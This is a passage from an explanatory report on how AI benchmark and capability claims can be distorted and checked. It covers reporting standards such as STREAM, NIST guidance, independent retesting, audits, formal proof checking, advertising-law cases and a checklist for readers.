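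Such a report would reveal several of the distortions described earlier. It has to state whether the tested model is the one customers will get, which would have exposed the difference between the two versions of o3. It also has to list the tools and sampling methods, give error ranges, and say who checked the answer key.

The standard also covers cherry-picking. A report must state what results would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether the company recorded this with a credible outsider before the test. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 independent tests. On each one, chance gives its model a statistically significant lead 2.5 percent of the time. The probability of at least one such lead is

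1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40 percent,

and the company could then publish that test alone. It couldn't do so unnoticed if it had already named the test that would count.

#### An invented "expert" baseline

In a hypothetical example, a company announces that its model "outperforms expert chemists" at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It reports only that the model answered 72 percent of 120 questions correctly, while six experts with doctorates averaged 61 percent. The table applies STREAM's three items on human baselines to this report.

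| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit | Points for the invented report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the people were | Their number, field, and education or experience | How the company recruited them | 0 (no field given) |
| How they scored | A suitable statistic, such as the average | Error range, reason for choosing the statistic, differences from the AI's test | 0.5 (average only) |
| How they worked | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives and time actually spent | 0 |

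The report gets half a point out of three. OpenAI's account of the experts behind its 69.7 percent GPQA baseline would do no better.

Now suppose the company supplies the missing details. The six were organic chemists it hired through a professional society. Each answered 30 of the questions, picked at random, with web access but no AI. They had four hours, spent about seven minutes on each question, and earned $150 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. The standard deviation of their scores was 10 points, so the 95 percent range for their average is about 50 to 72 percent.

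Once the company explains in a sentence why it chose the average, it gets all three points, but its headline looks weaker. The 11-point lead has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, because the panel was small and the model's own score is also uncertain. The "expert chemists" also turned out to be all organic chemists.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on a badly flawed test can meet every criterion in the standard, because the criteria cover only the reporting. But without the details in the report, outsiders would have no way to find the flaw. The reporting takes modest effort, since a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria. If some details could help an attacker, a company can share them privately with an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

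### NIST's guidance

STREAM covers what to report, while a draft guide from NIST, the US standards institute, also covers choosing a benchmark to fit the purpose, running the test and analysing the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The guide is voluntary, and NIST calls its practices preliminary.

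Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws attention to the reliability of agents, which an average score can conceal. NIST's report on statistics, AI 800-3, published in final form in February, gives an example from ordinary benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. When a model was given the same question repeatedly, its results varied more on the logic questions than on the tables. Taking a majority vote over several attempts would therefore tend to help more with the logic questions.

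NIST used a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is. Evaluators can use these estimates to identify questions that may be faulty. NIST also found that the difficulty labels on GPQA Diamond had little relation to how hard the questions were for the AI models. The method requires several runs per question and more assumptions than a simple average, although evaluators can test some of those assumptions against the data.

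On November 24, NIST opened a draft of further guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much more people can do with AI than without it, which the laboratory trial with novices measured.

A company can follow all of this guidance and still overstate a sound result. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of government institutes, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. Interpretation is the step at which "72 percent of 120 questions" becomes "outperforms expert chemists".

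### Independent testing

A complete report can still contain wrong numbers, so checking them requires repeating the test. Outside evaluators such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI do this with released models. When Epoch AI checked GPQA scores, it found no large inflation, so repeating a test can support a company's figures as well as expose errors.

A test with 198 short questions is cheap to repeat, but a run of ARC-AGI-3 can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Outsiders usually start testing after the launch, when the headline has already spread, and they can't see the training data or the results the company left out. They need the company's permission to test earlier, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

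OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath created a similar problem because it was a conflict of interest. Disclosing the funding earlier would have warned readers but wouldn't have removed the conflict.

#### Government institutes

Governments can pay for tests themselves, and companies may show them models or details that they would withhold from a small non-profit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the US centre of that name as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems.

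A government institute may be independent of the companies but not of politicians. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre still issues guidance, such as the uplift draft later that month, but the public can't use unpublished test results to check a company's claim.

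#### Secret questions

An independent body can also keep the test questions private. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that grades models on data only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will start with models that interpret both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

This protects against leaks better than a private benchmark whose questions a developer can see. But outsiders can't look for mistakes in the answer key, so a secret test needs its own reviewers. NIST could release each set of questions after replacing it, so that others could check the old scores.

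#### Professional auditors

Some researchers want AI to be checked from the inside, the way accountants check a company's books. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote such audits. AVERI proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's tests by outsiders with limited access, and the highest would be thorough enough to support an international treaty.

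AVERI is mainly concerned with safety and security, but an auditor with that much access could also check claims about ability. An auditor could count the tests a company ran but didn't publish, which an outside evaluator can't do with only the public product. Such a count might have revealed the private model versions Meta tested on Chatbot Arena.

Audits are slow and need scarce experts, and companies worry about leaks. An auditor who depends on a client's fees may also go easy on the client. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, call for a separation of powers between the tester and the tested in formal audits, but this doesn't settle who should pay for them.

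In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often recorded emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund could also work for AI companies, although AI is harder to measure than pollution.

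### Corrections

Independent testers and auditors will find mistakes in figures that are already in circulation. A score is easier to correct if it comes with the date and the versions of the test, model and harness. A public change log can then record the old number, the new one and the reason for the change. Such a log would have shown readers the edits to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement.

Testers can easily re-score old results if they kept the models' answers and only the answer key was wrong. If they rewrote a question, they have to run every model again, and some older models may no longer be available. In that case, Epoch AI's adjustment for the share of faulty problems is a reasonable substitute.

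Frequent new versions of a benchmark make it harder to follow a trend or settle a forecast. Statistical offices have the same problem when they change the basket of goods behind an inflation index, so they calculate the index with both the old and new baskets for an overlapping period. Benchmark makers could likewise run a few models on both versions and publish both scores. A correction won't reach everyone who saw the first headline, but people who check the source will find the right number.

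### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked without trusting the company. A program such as Lean goes through a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Anyone can download the proof and run the program. The check does not rely on an answer key, which could contain errors, and its result does not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first.

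People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intend. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers (the counting numbers and zero), and dividing by zero also gives 0. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard problem into an easier one. Checking a statement of a few lines and the definitions it uses is usually much less work than checking a proof of several hundred pages.

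Most capability claims can't be checked the way a proof can, because they are about how often a model succeeds. One correct diagnosis, for example, doesn't show that a model is better than doctors. Testing that claim requires a sample of patients, a group of doctors and someone to decide which diagnoses were right. Even in mathematics, a correct proof establishes the theorem but not a company's account of how often the model succeeds or how much human help it had.

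Software lies in between. Automatic tests can check a program without human judgment, but the tests in SWE-bench Pro sometimes accepted incomplete repairs, whereas a proof checker would reject an incomplete proof.

### Advertising law

The law can require a company to have evidence for a figure it uses to sell something. Under the long-standing policy of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on deceptive advertising, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it. If an ad says "tests show", the advertiser must have those tests. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a claim is false, only that the company lacked adequate evidence for it.

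In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found it 53 percent accurate. Workado had said it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing. The final order, in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

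The case shows how much an accuracy figure depends on the type of text tested. The mix of human and AI texts also matters. If people wrote 90 percent of the texts in a test, a detector that labels every text as human will be 90 percent accurate without catching any AI text.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and reached a settlement with it in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain such figures and how it calculates them if it uses them in marketing.

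A simple calculation shows how much evidence a rate like that requires. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000 only if

0.99999ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which means that n must be about 300,000. At five minutes per summary, the checking would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

#### Why "PhD-level" is harder to police

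A regulator can test a claim like "98 percent accurate", but there is no agreed test for "PhD-level". A company can defend that phrase by pointing to its model's score on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The FTC would first have to establish what customers take the phrase to mean. If they take it as a promise of dependable expertise, a GPQA score is poor evidence for it. But a court might treat the phrase as puffery, vague praise that reasonable buyers don't take as a statement of fact.

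This gives companies a bad incentive, because the vaguer claim carries less legal risk. Large customers can counter this by asking for an error rate and writing it into the contract.

Legal action is also slow, and a company may have replaced a model twice by the time a regulator has investigated a claim about it. Neither Workado nor Pieces had to pay a fine. The main benefit may be to other companies' customers, since an advertiser who has read about Workado has a reason to test a claim before making it.

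### What benchmarks can be trusted for

All these checks aim to make a score more accurate, but the computer scientist Moritz Hardt has a different view of what to take from a benchmark. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the critics' case that scores give a skewed picture of ability, especially when they are used to compare people with machines.

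*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues that benchmarks have been useful because they rank models well, and it treats rankings as their main scientific product. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that they made as unlike ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures don't carry over like this, even between similar datasets.

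On this view, "model A is better than model B" is a safer headline than "model A scores 90 percent", and both are safer than "model A is better than experts". A comparison with experts depends on the model's absolute score, so errors in the answer key or a change of harness can reverse it.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* makes a related distinction between two uses of benchmark scores. A researcher can use a score as a compass, to check whether a change improved a model, even if the exact score is off. Someone deciding whether a model is good enough for a job needs a certificate, so the score has to be accurate. People who defend benchmarks often have the first use in mind, while critics are objecting to the second.

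Rankings can fail too, as they did when models were run with different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 and when PHYBench's grader was faulty. The ImageNot experiment also gave every model the same training data. Today's developers choose their own, and one may have trained its model for the test far more than another. Hardt and his colleagues have suggested giving all models the same training for the test before comparing them, which would make the comparison fairer. Outsiders can do this easily with downloadable models, but need the developer's cooperation for others.

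#### A profession of model measurement

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, propose a discipline called "model metrology", whose specialists would take over the design of tests and build ones that predict how a system will do in a particular job. They compare this to the history of microscopes and telescopes, which experts in optics eventually took over making, although Galileo had built his own.

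An Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a discount the airline didn't offer. A general benchmark is unlikely to have predicted this. A specialist could have tested the chatbot by having a language model play pranksters and desperate travellers, then checking every reply against the airline's rules. Using new conversations each time would also make the test hard to memorise. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but the same test would have worked.

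Hollek and colleagues add a way to measure how much of a job such a test covers. Experts list what the system must do and weight each item by the harm a failure would cause. Suppose a chatbot for a measles outbreak has three requirements. Asking about a patient's vaccination status has a weight of 8, and the other two have a weight of 1 each. A test of only those two would cover two-thirds of the list but 20 percent of the weight. By this measure, a claim about "patient care" based mostly on tests with medical records would also appear poorly supported.

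Nobody can build a separate test for every job, and many buyers want to know which model is best overall. Results on different benchmarks tend to agree, so a general ranking is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, and Saxon and colleagues go too far in thinking that general benchmarks can't measure which model is best overall. A buyer can then test two or three models from the shortlist on the actual job. NIST is developing a framework for organisations that want to do this, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

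### Which check catches what

| Distortion | Most useful check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or vague "expert" baseline | STREAM's baseline items | A weak baseline with a full description, if nobody reads it |
| Special harness or many attempts | Full list of settings, plus an outside test at ordinary ones | Abilities that the outside tester's setup holds back |
| Tested model differs from the released one | Exact version number and a test of the released model | Later changes to the product |
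| Lead due to chance | Error ranges and repeated runs | Errors that affect every run |
| Company publishes only its best results | Test named in advance, or an audit of internal records | Tests that the company hides from the auditor |
| Wrong answer key or bad grader | Review of both passes and failures, then re-scoring | Mistakes that the reviewers share |
| Leaked questions | Questions held by an independent body | Faults in questions that nobody else can see |
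| Test narrower than the claim | Measure of coverage and a trial on the actual job | Situations that the experts didn't think of |
| False accuracy figure in an advertisement | Advertising law | Vague claims such as "PhD-level" |

A reader who meets a new figure can get a long way with a few questions:

- What was the test, and what did one typical question look like?
- What is the figure a percentage of?
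- Who were the people in the comparison, and what time and tools did they have?
- Was it the model that customers can use, at ordinary settings and with one attempt?
- How large is the margin of error, and is the lead larger?
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and has anyone else repeated it?
- Could faulty questions or a poor setup have made the score too low?
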